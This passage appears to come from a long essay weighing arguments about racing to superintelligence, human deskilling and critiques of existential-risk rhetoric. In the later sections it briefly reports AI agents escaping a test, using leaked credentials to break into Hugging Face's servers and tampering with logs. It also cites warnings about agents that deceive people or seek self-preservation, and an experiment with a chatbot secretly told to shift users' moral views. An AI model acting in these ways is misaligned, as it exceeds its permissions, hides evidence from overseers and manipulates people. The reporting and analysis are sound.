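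Zuckerberg's position on open models has also shifted. In 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", meaning which models it would let anyone download and alter (Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*). A year later he thought it would be a mistake to restrict open models and promised that Meta would soon release more of them.

### The cost of waiting

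If superintelligence would cure diseases and make people richer, then every year without it leaves people sicker and poorer than they could be. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) oppose hurrying, but they accept that, all else being equal, getting such benefits sooner is better.

Some invented figures show how much depends on "all else being equal". About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence could prevent half of those deaths, a year's delay would mean 30 million more deaths. But a delay that reduced the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save an expected 80 million lives. On these figures, waiting a year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.4 percentage points, and a terrible mistake if it doesn't lower the risk at all. Disagreements about delay are therefore often about what people would do with the extra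 time.

Those who want to press on doubt that the extra time from slowing down would help much. They argue that safety researchers need powerful models to study, because findings about weak ones may not carry over, and that powerful models can do some of the research themselves. Slowing AI would therefore slow safety research too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if development goes twice as fast, each generation of models is the newest for only half as long, so researchers get less done before something more dangerous replaces it. This holds unless better models speed up safety research at least as much as they speed up everything else. Their stronger reply is that better models do little to speed up lawmaking, or an agreement between the United States and China that gives the loser of a race no reason to start a war.

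### The race argument

*Race framing* presents AI development as a contest that one country or company must win. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. They also quote the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". Trump's speech to the United Nations in September 2026 used the same framing.

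Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct the argument behind such statements from four assumptions:

1. Developers can build AGI, or something still more powerful, soon.
2. Whoever controls it while competitors do not will have a *decisive strategic advantage*, which Bostrom defined as enough of a lead to achieve "complete world domination".
3. A country's safety and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage. Americans mostly fear that an authoritarian state would use it to make its rule permanent.
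4. A rival is already racing, or soon will be.

If all four are true, a government should avoid slowing its own developers and try to slow its rival's. Zuckerberg applies this to regulation, writing that delaying American models "even by a month" could endanger the country's lead, and that falling behind would almost certainly be a bigger security problem than any specific danger from AI. OpenAI has used the race with China to argue against rules on copyrighted training material.

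Progress in 2026 has made the first assumption easier to accept. The third is hard to deny if a decisive advantage is possible, since few countries would want to live at the mercy of a rival. Even if the United States won, the safety of the rest of the world would depend on what American leaders, or the companies that owned the machines, did with the power.

### Would a lead be decisive?

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a country that alone possessed superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs, because they think such a country could speed up every kind of military invention at once. For example, it might find all of its enemy's nuclear submarines, which would remove the threat of retaliation.

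The advantage would come mainly from AI that does AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a machine researcher that works a hundred times as fast as a person, copied ten thousand times. Even if these copies made progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year. A country that reached this stage two months before its rival could make twenty months' worth of progress, at the old pace, before the rival got started.

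But the leader also has to stay ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suspect that domination would take more than a one-step lead, and might require a system many generations better than the rival's. Followers can catch up cheaply by training their models on the answers of better ones, and spies can steal a model. On a five-level scale of computer security, where the top level would keep out the best-equipped states, AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three. Better AI also takes time to become military strength, because factories still have to make large numbers of drones and other weapons.

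Zuckerberg's essay says that competitors copy innovations "within months", and concludes that even a two-month lead is incredibly valuable. Such a lead may well be valuable to a company, since customers want the newest model. But if rivals do copy everything within months, no country's lead will last long enough for it to dominate the world, unless AI research speeds up so much that a few months are enough. That possibility is the best case for the race, and nobody has yet shown how likely it is.

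### Does restraint hand the lead to the rival?

A country with a long lead can use some of it to work on safety. Zuckerberg accepts this, writing that if American companies were more than a few months ahead, taking extra time might lead to "safer solutions". He also thinks that US controls on the export of advanced chips have slowed foreign developers. If he is right, the controls have given American companies more time, and a month's delay in the United States would not necessarily lose the race.

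Racing to build superintelligence can lose a country the advantage it seeks, because a rival that expects to be dominated has a strong reason to strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that superintelligence could be decisive, but they reject the Commission's Manhattan Project because of this risk. They argue that satellites would easily spot such a site, and that China would not stand by while the United States built a machine to rule over it. They instead propose deterrence, which they call *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*. Each power would warn the others that it would sabotage any attempt at a monopoly, first by tampering with the software or hacking the cooling systems, and as a last resort with missiles. Ideally, no power would then make the attempt, and superintelligence would come later.

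This plan's weakness is that each side has to know what the other is doing. Satellite images can show a new data centre but not a better training method, so a government could misread its rival's progress and bomb a harmless building or miss a dangerous one. Hendrycks and colleagues ask for more openness about data centres partly to prevent such mistakes.

They also describe how a race can lead people to accept greater risks. Before the first atomic test, some scientists feared that the explosion would set fire to the atmosphere, and Arthur Compton, one of the bomb project's leaders, set the highest acceptable chance at three in a million. Officials who believe that nothing would be worse than losing to China might accept a greater than one in ten chance that people lose control of AI.

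### Can talk of a race start one?

In "An AI Race for Strategic Advantage: Rhetoric and Risks" (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that talk of an AI race is dangerous even if nobody is racing, because it makes careful debate and cooperation harder. They argued that it can also start a real race by convincing each side that the other is already racing, and that developers in a race have reasons to neglect safety.

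Whether this can happen depends on what each country stands to gain. The table shows country A's payoff in each possible outcome, and country B's payoffs mirror A's. The middle column uses Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's figures for the race argument, where only the order of the numbers matters. The right-hand column shows the payoffs if racing alone is dangerous too, because a hurried developer may lose control of its machine or provoke an attack.

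| Outcome | Payoff to A under the race argument | Payoff to A if racing alone is also dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| A races, B holds back | 4 | 2 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| A holds back, B races | 0 | 0 |

Under the race argument, country A does better by racing whatever country B does. Its payoff is 4 rather than 3 if B holds back, and 2 rather than 0 if B races. B reasons the same way, so both race and end up worse off than if both had held back. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, and talk doesn't change it because both countries would race even if neither said anything.

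In the right-hand column, A should do whatever it expects B to do. With these numbers, it should race if it thinks B is more likely than not to race. Suppose A's leaders put that chance at 40%, and then a few speeches in B's capital about winning raise it to 60%. A starts to race, and B's leaders see this and race too. Neither country wanted this outcome, but each can now cite the other's behavior as proof that it was right to race. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning applies to situations with payoffs like these.

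Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff when both countries race from 2 to 1, to reflect the chance of catastrophe. That alone doesn't change A's best choice, since 1 is still better than the 0 it gets by holding back while its rival races. But they add that extinction might be worse than a rival's victory. If the danger pushed the payoff below zero, A would do better to hold back even against a rival certain to race.

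The obvious reply to Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh is that China and the United States would compete over chips, customers and weapons even if no politician ever used the word "race". The Chinese government's 2017 plan aims to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims to spread AI through most of the economy by the same year. But neither plan makes superintelligence the goal, and a country that wants AI in its factories isn't necessarily seeking world domination. China may have important aims it hasn't published, but Americans who are sure it is racing to superintelligence need better evidence than these plans.

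There is clearer evidence of a race between companies. Zuckerberg writes that once AI systems can improve themselves, any laboratory that doesn't give them substantial computing power to do so "will inherently fall behind". According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic has told investors much the same about its own business. Mowshowitz also reads the prospectus as ruling out a slowdown by Anthropic alone. Companies would still face these pressures if they used gentler language.

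A way for each side to check on the other might help. If one side could see that its rival was holding back, speeches about winning would matter much less. Hendrycks and colleagues think that without such checks any treaty would be "toothless", because each side would fear the other's secret work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more hopeful that governments can influence whether their rivals race, through cooperation and perhaps careful deterrence.

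## The objection that calling AI superhuman devalues human beings

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh and former AI ethicist at Google, thinks that people who promise superhuman AI and people who warn about it both mistakenly describe a machine that feels nothing as a greater version of a human being. She argues that this teaches people to think less of themselves. She made her case in a May 2024 essay for Noema and in her book *The AI Mirror*, published the same year.

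### Vallor's argument

The essay begins with a disagreement between Vallor and Yoshua Bengio at a machine learning conference in September 2023. In her keynote, Vallor had criticized talk of superhuman AI, and Bengio then talked about superhuman AI throughout his presentation. She asked him how a system without self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman "merely by being a faster problem-solver". According to Vallor, he interrupted her to ask, "You don't think that your brain is a machine?" He then asked why a silicon machine could not perform any of the computations that a brain does.

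Vallor doubts that computation fully explains the brain, but she accepts that serious people think so. What shocked her was that Bengio would not grant that human intelligence goes well beyond what current AI tools do. She decided that they disagreed about people rather than about machines. (This is her account, and she adds that he came back to the question later, looking for common ground.)

Her argument has five steps:

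1. "Superhuman" means human, but more so.
2. Today's AI systems are not conscious, feel nothing and have no moral understanding.
3. They can therefore count as superhuman only if being human amounts to completing tasks.
4. Talk of superhuman AI spreads this low view of human beings into schools, work and politics.
5. People who accept it lose confidence in human judgement and leave more decisions to machines, which weakens the judgement that self-government needs.

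Vallor supports the first step with the example of Superman. Rockets can fly and forklifts can lift heavy things, but nobody calls them superhuman. Nor does anyone talk about "superhuman cheetahs", although a cheetah can outrun any person. Superman deserves the word, she argues, because he also loves, grieves, hopes and doubts, and does so more intensely than the rest of us.

Vallor's main example of the third step is the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, which leaves out whatever has no market price, such as an afternoon spent playing with your child. She calls this a "bait-and-switch", because AGI used to mean AI that could match the whole human mind. She told the science magazine Nautilus that the goal is now "something that your boss can replace you with", and that it could be "as mindless as a toaster".

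On the fourth step, she says that when she tells audiences that chatbots are only generating likely words, someone often replies, quite seriously, "But so are we." She thinks that since the industrial age began, employers have encouraged people to see themselves as inefficient machines, and that many schools now train children to produce the expected answers on tests, much as a chatbot does.

### Does the word reduce people to tasks?

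Researchers who call a chess program superhuman mean only that it plays better than the best people. Vallor allows for this use in her essay, since she distinguishes superhuman speed or accuracy from "being superhuman". She objects to "superhuman AI" as the name of a kind of thing. She is probably right that many people who hear the phrase imagine a superior being, but the word is used more loosely in ordinary English than her examples suggest. Someone can say that a dog has a superhuman sense of smell without implying that the dog is superior to people.

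The third step is the weakest. A doctor can say that a program reads scans better than she does and still believe that comforting a frightened patient is the most important part of her work. Bengio's definition, which refers to a "vast array of tasks", is likewise a claim about results, and it would demean people only if he added that they are nothing more than the results they produce.

His question about the brain suggests nearly the opposite of the claim that people only complete tasks. If a brain is a machine, then some other machine might one day have everything a person has, including feelings. He and Vallor seem to have been discussing different questions. She asked about the systems companies were selling in 2023, and he answered with what machines could do in principle.

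Vallor also calls people "machines of a biological sort", according to a critical review of *The AI Mirror* in the magazine Comment. The review objects that it is then hard to see what is wrong with handing difficult tasks to other machines. But a machine that can suffer and love differs morally from one that can't, whatever either is made of. The review's better complaint is that Vallor never clearly explains what human beings are, and so has no clear standard for judging whether they are in decline.

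Her history of the definitions is also too simple. In 1950 Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with a test of whether their answers could pass for a person's. Good's and Bostrom's definitions were also about performance, long before OpenAI existed. The charter added the criterion of economic value, which OpenAI later dropped. Vallor's charge is fair against anyone who still uses the charter's wording or measures AGI by profits.

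Another reply is that AI could be dangerous without feeling anything. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) argues that the danger comes from agents, systems that pursue goals and act on their own, because they may deceive people or try to preserve themselves. He proposes building AI that understands the world without pursuing goals, and using it to keep agents in check. In an online FAQ, Bengio adds that an AI system could be catastrophic without surpassing people at everything, as long as it could manipulate people or pay them to act for it.

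Vallor accepts much of this. She agrees that it is dangerous to put unreliable AI in charge of vital infrastructure or weapons, but says the point can be made without the word "superhuman". Bengio's answer supports her on this point, because if a system could cause a catastrophe while being worse than people at many things, a warning can name the abilities that matter, such as hacking and persuasion, without comparing AI with humanity as a whole. But *The AI Mirror* goes further than her essay, saying that warnings of existential risk "profoundly misunderstand the risk AI poses to humanity", and nothing about the meaning of "superhuman" supports that claim.

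### What the results of 2026 have overtaken

Vallor wrote in *The AI Mirror* that today's AI systems "can't think their way out of a paper bag". She told Nautilus that these systems just recirculate old patterns "with slight statistical variations" and that nobody was anywhere near AGI. She also said that if you press a model on its reasoning, the explanation "will collapse into nonsense very quickly".

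Claude's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis and the break-in by AI agents at Hugging Face have made these descriptions out of date. Every step of a proof has to hold, and there was no earlier proof of the hypothesis for a machine to copy. Vallor was describing the models of 2024, and many experts shared her view of them, but it was a poor guide to what came next.

Other parts of her description have held up. A correct proof doesn't show that a model's account of how it found the proof is accurate, or that the model experiences anything. For Vallor, thinking without experience is "like water without the hydrogen". On that definition, no list of achievements could show that a machine thinks, so none could refute the second step of her argument. But if a machine can settle a famous problem in mathematics without "thinking", then telling people that machines don't think doesn't help them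 understand what machines can do to them.

Her image of AI as a mirror needs a similar correction. She argues that developers build AI from records of the past, so it can only show us what we have already been. She asks whether anyone would climb an unfamiliar mountain while looking in a mirror pointed behind them, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review. Her argument is no longer believable about mathematics, but it is more convincing about values. A model that can prove new theorems could still learn prejudices from past decisions. Amazon scrapped a recruitment tool in 2018 because it was ranking women lower, according to the same review.

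### Does impressive AI make people think less of each other?

The fourth step is a claim about psychology. Kim and McGill (2024) tested a similar claim in *AI-induced dehumanization*, a series of online experiments on how descriptions of machines affect people's view of other people. They proposed that a machine with apparent feelings seems to belong in the same category as humans, and that because it still seems less than fully human, including it lowers people's view of the category as a whole.

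In an experiment by Kim and McGill, 451 people watched a robot either dance, which made it seem to have more of a mind, or do parkour. Half of them also read that the robot could see infrared and X-rays, far beyond any human ability. All of them then rated people in general on a seven-point scale with items such as "mechanical and cold, like a robot". Among those who hadn't read about the robot's vision, the dancing robot led to a more dehumanizing score than the parkour robot, 3.32 against 2.99. Among those who had, it led to a less dehumanizing score, 2.83 against 3.16. Kim and McGill think the strange abilities reminded people that a robot is a different kind of thing from a human.

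Another experiment, with 651 people, compared three imaginary AI services. Participants who read about a therapy program that responded to emotions scored 3.12 on the same scale. Those who read about a brilliant medical diagnosis program scored 2.92, not significantly different from the 2.86 scored by those who read about a simple survey tool.

The effect also appeared when people made a real choice. In a further study of 280 people, some read that AI could "feel" emotions and others read that it could not. All then read about harsh working conditions at Amazon and chose between an Amazon and a Costco gift card, which they would receive if they won a draw. About 65% of those who had read that AI could feel emotions chose Amazon, compared with 52% of the others.

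These results support one part of Vallor's case and count against another. She objects to Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion that language models may have feelings of a sort, and the experiments suggest that such claims can make people value each other a little less. But she also fears descriptions of AI as cold and enormously capable. In these studies, describing AI as highly intelligent did not by itself make people value each other less, and describing it as having abilities beyond the human range, such as X-ray vision, made people seem more human. The differences were small, and Kim and McGill measured them within minutes. A machine that reasoned better than people might also have a different effect, since X-ray vision is not a form of intelligence.

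Earlier research by Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, described in *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023), is more encouraging. About 800 people read an article about either the AI revolution or trees, then rated how essential 20 attributes are to being human. People who had read about AI gave higher ratings to attributes they thought machines lacked, such as morality, personality and relationships. They did not give lower ratings to logic or language, although machines were getting good at both. Vallor hopes for roughly this effect at the end of her essay, where she cites the philosopher Albert Borgmann's observation that microwave ovens led people to value real cooking more.

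*Large Language Models Have Divergent Effects on Self-Perceptions of Mind*, in the newsletter pilyoung, summarizes contrary research in which people who had seen what ChatGPT could do began to doubt that the human mind was unique in what it does or even in what it feels. Impressive machines may well lead people both to doubt their own intelligence and to care more about friendship. So far the evidence doesn't show that talk of superhuman AI has lowered people's opinion of humanity overall.

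### Moral deskilling

Vallor also worries about *moral deskilling*, her term for the loss of practical judgement that happens when people stop exercising it. Practical judgement is the ability to see what a situation calls for when no rule settles the matter. Vallor writes in *The AI Mirror* that "We acquire virtues by doing", and like Aristotle she thinks people gain practical judgement only by using it.

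A manager who has to decide which of two employees gets Christmas off will probably make some poor decisions at first, hear the complaints and improve. If software makes every such decision for her, she may never learn. When the software makes a cruel decision, she may not notice, or may not trust herself to overrule it.

Vallor first described this in 2013. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) found that the research on moral deskilling is still mostly conceptual, so most of the evidence has to come from studies of other skills. The table shows how well people performed without AI, depending on whether they had recently been using it. The first three rows give the share of problems they solved, and the other rows give the share of bowel examinations in which doctors found the growths they were looking for.

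| Task, done without AI | No recent AI use | After using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 74% | 57% |
| Fractions, second trial | 77% | 71% |
| Reading comprehension | 89% | 76% |
| Colonoscopy, Poland | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Colonoscopy, Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 27.2% |
| Colonoscopy, Norway, inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 36.3% |

The first three rows come from Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. They recruited 1,222 Americans online and randomly gave some an AI assistant, then removed it without warning before the last three problems. The first trial was flawed because it excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, and weak participants with an assistant could avoid exclusion by copying its answers. The second trial fixed this by testing everyone beforehand, and the gap shrank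 from 17 points to 6.

People who had used AI also gave up more often in the first trial, skipping 20% of the final problems compared with 11% for the others. In the second trial, this difference was too small to be statistically reliable. The losses in that trial were concentrated among the 61% who said they had mainly asked the assistant for answers. Those who asked for hints did about as well as people who had no AI, though they chose that approach themselves and may have been more motivated to begin with.

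The trials lasted about 15 minutes, and the test came right after. Nobody was paid for correct answers, so some people may have done worse because they were annoyed at losing their assistant. The trials are good evidence that people who let a machine do the work miss out on practice, but they can't show whether those people lose a skill for good.

The colonoscopy studies followed professionals for much longer, and their results conflict. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the Polish study, in which 19 experienced doctors performed 1,443 colonoscopies without AI in the three months before and the three months after their clinics introduced it. The detection rate for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, fell by six percentage points. But the study was not randomized, so differences in patients or season might explain some of the fall.

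*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used AI, and found no loss of skill. The inexperienced doctors seemed to improve, but most of that improvement disappeared once the researchers allowed for differences between individual doctors, some of whom did only a few examinations in the last phase. Among experienced doctors, the margin of error rules out a fall as large as the Polish estimate. However, the Norwegian study counted polyps above a certain size instead of adenomas and, like the Polish study, wasn't randomized. Deskilling in colonoscopy looks possible but far from inevitable.

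Moral judgement, unlike the perceptual task of spotting a polyp, often has no right answer, and researchers have mostly studied how AI influences people's moral views rather than whether it weakens their ability to form them. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, gave 165 people in Russia a series of dilemmas about sacrificing one life to save several. Some heard six actors agree on an unpopular answer, and others heard it from a supposed AI, actually a set of recordings. On an index where a lower score meant more conformity, people scored 1.12 with the human majority, 1.23 with an AI that gave reasons and 1.56 with an AI that gave only its answer. The difference between the two AI scores is partly reassuring, since people ought to be more open to an answer that comes with reasons, but a sentence or two of philosophy was apparently enough to sway them.

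In a smaller experiment, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people discussed moral scenarios with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their minds. They didn't realize what it was doing. Their judgements moved in the direction it was told to push them, and had moved further two weeks later. The danger here is manipulation, and people with excellent judgement might be vulnerable to it too.

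The best evidence about ordinary life comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which used an automated tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. The study looked for conversations in which users might end up with false beliefs, hand their value judgements to Claude, or let it take decisions that should express their own values. Severe cases of each made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were more common when people asked about relationships. Some users let Claude label a partner "toxic" or sent messages it had written without changing a word, and a few regretted it afterwards, saying things like "it wasn't me". Users rated conversations with at least a moderate risk of these problems more highly than average. Such conversations also seemed to become more common in feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025, for reasons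 Sharma and colleagues couldn't identify.

They also point out that losing a skill is not always a loss of power. Sailors who navigate by satellite have forgotten how to steer by the stars and are no worse off. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) argues that handing over technical work could free people to exercise judgement, so that deskilling becomes "re-skilling". A doctor who no longer has to look for polyps might have more time to talk to her patients. But this works only if people keep the judgement for themselves. The paper concedes that people may always hand over the same skill first, and that there is no sure way to prevent it.

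*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) gives two reasons to worry more about chatbots than about calculators. Chatbots make mistakes, while calculators almost never do, and chatbots can replace reasoning, writing and judgement all at once rather than one narrow skill. As AI improves, the first reason gets weaker but the second gets stronger, because people have less reason to do the work themselves. Vallor's argument about practice, unlike her remarks about paper bags, doesn't depend on AI being bad at anything.

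### What self-government would lose

Citizens and their representatives use practical judgement all the time. Suppose a town has to close its library or cancel its evening buses. An AI system might forecast the costs of each better than any councillor, but someone still has to decide whether a child's place to study matters more than a cleaner's journey home, and then explain the decision to the people who lost out.

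Vallor once told a leading figure in AGI research that justice has no mathematical solution, because its conflicting values don't fit on a single scale, so people have to deliberate and negotiate. He replied, "I think that just means you're bad at math." If councillors came to agree with him, they would let AI choose between the library and buses, and would get worse at making such choices themselves. Voters who constantly heard that people are slower, more biased and less rational than AI might stop trusting each other to make them. Vallor also thinks the idea that the time for human decisions is over repeats an old authoritarian claim that people are unfit to govern themselves.

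Someone can accept that AI is better than people at nearly every task and still reject this conclusion. People have a right to a say in how their town is run because they have to live there, whether or not they are the best judges available. But this right would be worth much less to people who had lost the habit of using it, so Vallor's concern about practice remains even if her concern about confidence is overstated.

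None of these studies tested voters, jurors or officials, and none shows that people rely on AI because somebody called it superhuman. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) cites Microsoft research in which people with more confidence in generative AI did less critical thinking. Talk of superhuman machines could make people think less if it raises that confidence, but the finding may also reflect that people who dislike thinking hard are quicker to trust AI. Participants in Liu and colleagues' trials could get a solution by typing "answer?", and most of those who did probably did so because it was easy. If so, a council worried about its members' judgement would do better to have them write down their own reasons before they see the AI's recommendation than to argue about what to call the AI.

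## The objection that the talk hides present harms and serves AI companies

Vallor objects to what talk of superhuman AI does to people's opinion of themselves. Other critics ask who gains from it, and they usually make three claims together:

- *Diversion*: attention to extinction takes attention away from present harms such as bias, surveillance, fraud and bad working conditions.
- *Advertisement*: a company that warns that its product could end the world is also telling investors how powerful the product is.
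- *Capture*: companies that define the danger also get to write the rules.

Each of the objection's claims could be true without the others. A frightening announcement might attract investors without making anyone care less about biased hiring software. A professor who owns no shares in AI companies could draw attention away from that software without meaning to.

O'Sullivan (2025), a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, makes all three claims in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*. He calls talk of superintelligence "a sophisticated apparatus of power". In his view, the people who build AI and warn about it have cast themselves as "humanity's reluctant guardians", a role that requires huge investment and very little regulation.

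### Profit or belief?

The critics disagree about whether the people giving the warnings mean them. O'Sullivan mostly thinks company heads don't. His main example is the OpenAI board's attempt to dismiss Altman in November 2023 over concerns about his candour. Employees who had joined to save humanity threatened to leave unless he came back, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned. O'Sullivan concludes, "It was never about saving humanity; it was about profit." Employees may have thought Altman was the best person to keep the technology safe, so the episode doesn't prove that. But it is good evidence that the board couldn't restrain the company when its main investor disagreed.

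Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, put more weight on belief. Their 2024 paper *The TESCREAL Bundle* takes its title from an acronym for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Broadly, followers of these movements hope that technology will carry people beyond their biological limits, or give great weight to people who might live in the far future. Gebru and Torres trace the goal of building AGI through these movements to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They argue that the racism and ableism of eugenics are still widespread among people pursuing AGI, and that developers use the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to "evade accountability". They advise researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead, because researchers can work out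 safety procedures for those.

This history can't show that predictions about superintelligence are wrong, because whether they are right depends on evidence about machines, not on who first made them. It might explain why developers overlook some of the people their systems harm, but confirming that would require evidence about the developers' current decisions. The advice about defined tasks doesn't depend on the history, and many people who want to ban superintelligence could accept it.

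Maréchal is blunter and calls the believers a cult. Some of them expect to upload their minds and merge with AGI. She thinks journalists and officials find this too bizarre to discuss, yet treat the believers' conclusions, such as the claim that AI is the most transformative technology of all time, as settled fact. She is probably right that politicians should know what the people they consult believe. But she describes superintelligence as "sentient, omniscient and omnipotent", and neither Bostrom's definition nor the one in the 2025 statement requires any of these. People can think mind uploading is nonsense and still worry about AI agents that break into other companies' servers. One signatory of the 2025 statement was the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore, who is presumably not a transhumanist.

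### Diversion

O'Sullivan thinks the debate has abandoned people whom AI already harms. In Amazon's warehouses, he writes, handheld devices set workers' routes, monitor their bathroom breaks and automatically fire those who fall behind. Hundreds of thousands of content moderators, mostly in poorer countries, spend their days looking at images of violence and child abuse so that AI systems can learn to filter them. He argues that money draws attention away from these people. Philanthropists in the effective altruism movement, who try to calculate how to do the most good, have paid for a lot of research on AI safety, and young researchers choose their topics accordingly.

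Promises about AGI can also divert attention from present harms. *The AGI Mythology*, the opening part of the AI Now Institute's report *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025), calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". It gives the example of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed the climate damage from data centres because, he argued, people won't coordinate to solve climate change and AGI has the best chance of solving it. Earlier enthusiasts for technology at least had to explain how their invention would solve the problem.

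Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with American cigarette makers, who met in December 1953 and decided to respond to evidence of harm by asking for more research. He thinks AI companies respond by talking about much larger future harms instead. By his account, US government documents from 2016 and European Commission documents from 2021 did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. In March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Musk and others signed the pause letter. That September, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the warning about extinction and, moments later, praised American companies' voluntary rules. Kayser-Bril adds that she later pushed to weaken the Act.

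The order of events fits Kayser-Bril's explanation, but it also fits others. ChatGPT came out between the Commission's documents and the pause letter, and it could have frightened people without a company strategy. The letter is also an odd way to hide present harms, since its signatories asked about propaganda and lost jobs as well as loss of control. Kayser-Bril doubts that company heads planned this in secret. He thinks it more likely that they saw the story worked and kept telling it.

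Sinha argues that the vocabulary is part of the problem. When a chatbot invents a court case, companies and newspapers call it a "hallucination". Sinha objects that the word suggests a mind that normally perceives the truth and has briefly lost touch with it, whereas the program is constantly unreliable because it only ever predicts likely text.

Sinha makes a similar complaint about reports of "rogue agency" in the Hugging Face break-in. Readers told about rogue agents may well ask fewer questions about the company that was running them. But readers told only, in Sinha's preferred terms, that a text-prediction engine had malfunctioned would not learn that the agents got past the barriers around their test, used leaked credentials to enter Hugging Face's servers and tampered with the logs.

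The break-in also makes it harder to separate present harms from future ones. In December 2025 O'Sullivan could treat machines that escape their developers' control as a matter for theory. By the following August, OpenAI had paused parts of its training for two weeks because of an attack by its own models, according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*

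Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, break the diversion argument into two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets company heads dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation, lets companies turn public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future systems. The second is that these effects distract from present harms. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI, for example, grew nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains that better. California's governor vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks and signed several about deepfakes, which is the opposite of what we would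 expect if the argument were right.

Uuk and co-authors find the argument "largely unsupported", though they accept that some conflicts are real. For example, removing prejudice from training data might do nothing to prevent extinction, so a developer with a limited budget may have to choose between the two. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which organized the pause letter. That is a reason to check the examples, most of which date from 2023 and 2024. It is no better a reason to dismiss them than a company's financial interest is to dismiss its warnings.

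Both sides cite President Biden's executive order on AI. Swoboda and colleagues point out that it covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. O'Sullivan agrees that it mentioned these topics, but says it placed its strongest requirements on companies that train very large models. Both descriptions are accurate, so counting the topics in a law won't settle the dispute.

Tracking news coverage, bills and enforcement budgets over time would provide better evidence. If talk of extinction diverts attention and resources from present harms, the coverage, bills and budgets devoted to those harms should shrink as such talk grows, and shrink more than in places with less of it. In an experiment, people who have just read about extinction should care less about present harms than people who have read something else. If concern about both rises together, the claim is wrong about public opinion, although it might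 still be right about research grants or parliamentary time.

### Advertisement

In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word *criti-hype*. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) defines it as criticism that "both needs and feeds the hype of the technologies it critiques". One example is Senator Jeff Merkley's worry that governments could use emotion-recognition software to pick out dissidents in public with great accuracy. The paper classes such software as "Impossible AI". A law against this imaginary, accurate software would do little for a job applicant whom real emotion-recognition software wrongly marks as dishonest.

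Vinsel was criticizing critics of technology. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* reports that in 2024 he complained again that academics who deplore technology's harms prefer to study fashionable inventions that hardly anyone uses yet. Other writers have applied much the same idea to companies. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* quotes the journalist Brian Merchant, who wrote that "AI doomsaying is absolutely everywhere" and that this was just what OpenAI wanted.

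Brian Phillips, in a passage reprinted by the blog ayjay (2026), observes that when Ford launches a pickup truck, its chief executive doesn't give speeches about how much deadlier it will make the roads. He argues that AI companies do talk about their products' dangers in something like this way, because "The company that can end the world controls the future" and investors will pay for a share of that. Naureckas (2026), in *The AI Mythos*, finds this plausible. Phillips was writing about Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 but decided not to release to the public. In a statement quoted by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Anthropic said the reason was the model's "large increase in capabilities", an explanation that is both a warning and a boast.

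Warnings about AI might work as advertising even when the speaker wants the opposite. The AI Now Institute compares this to the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to suppress something makes it famous. People who hear that AI is terrifyingly powerful may decide that they should use it, or that their country must keep it from China.

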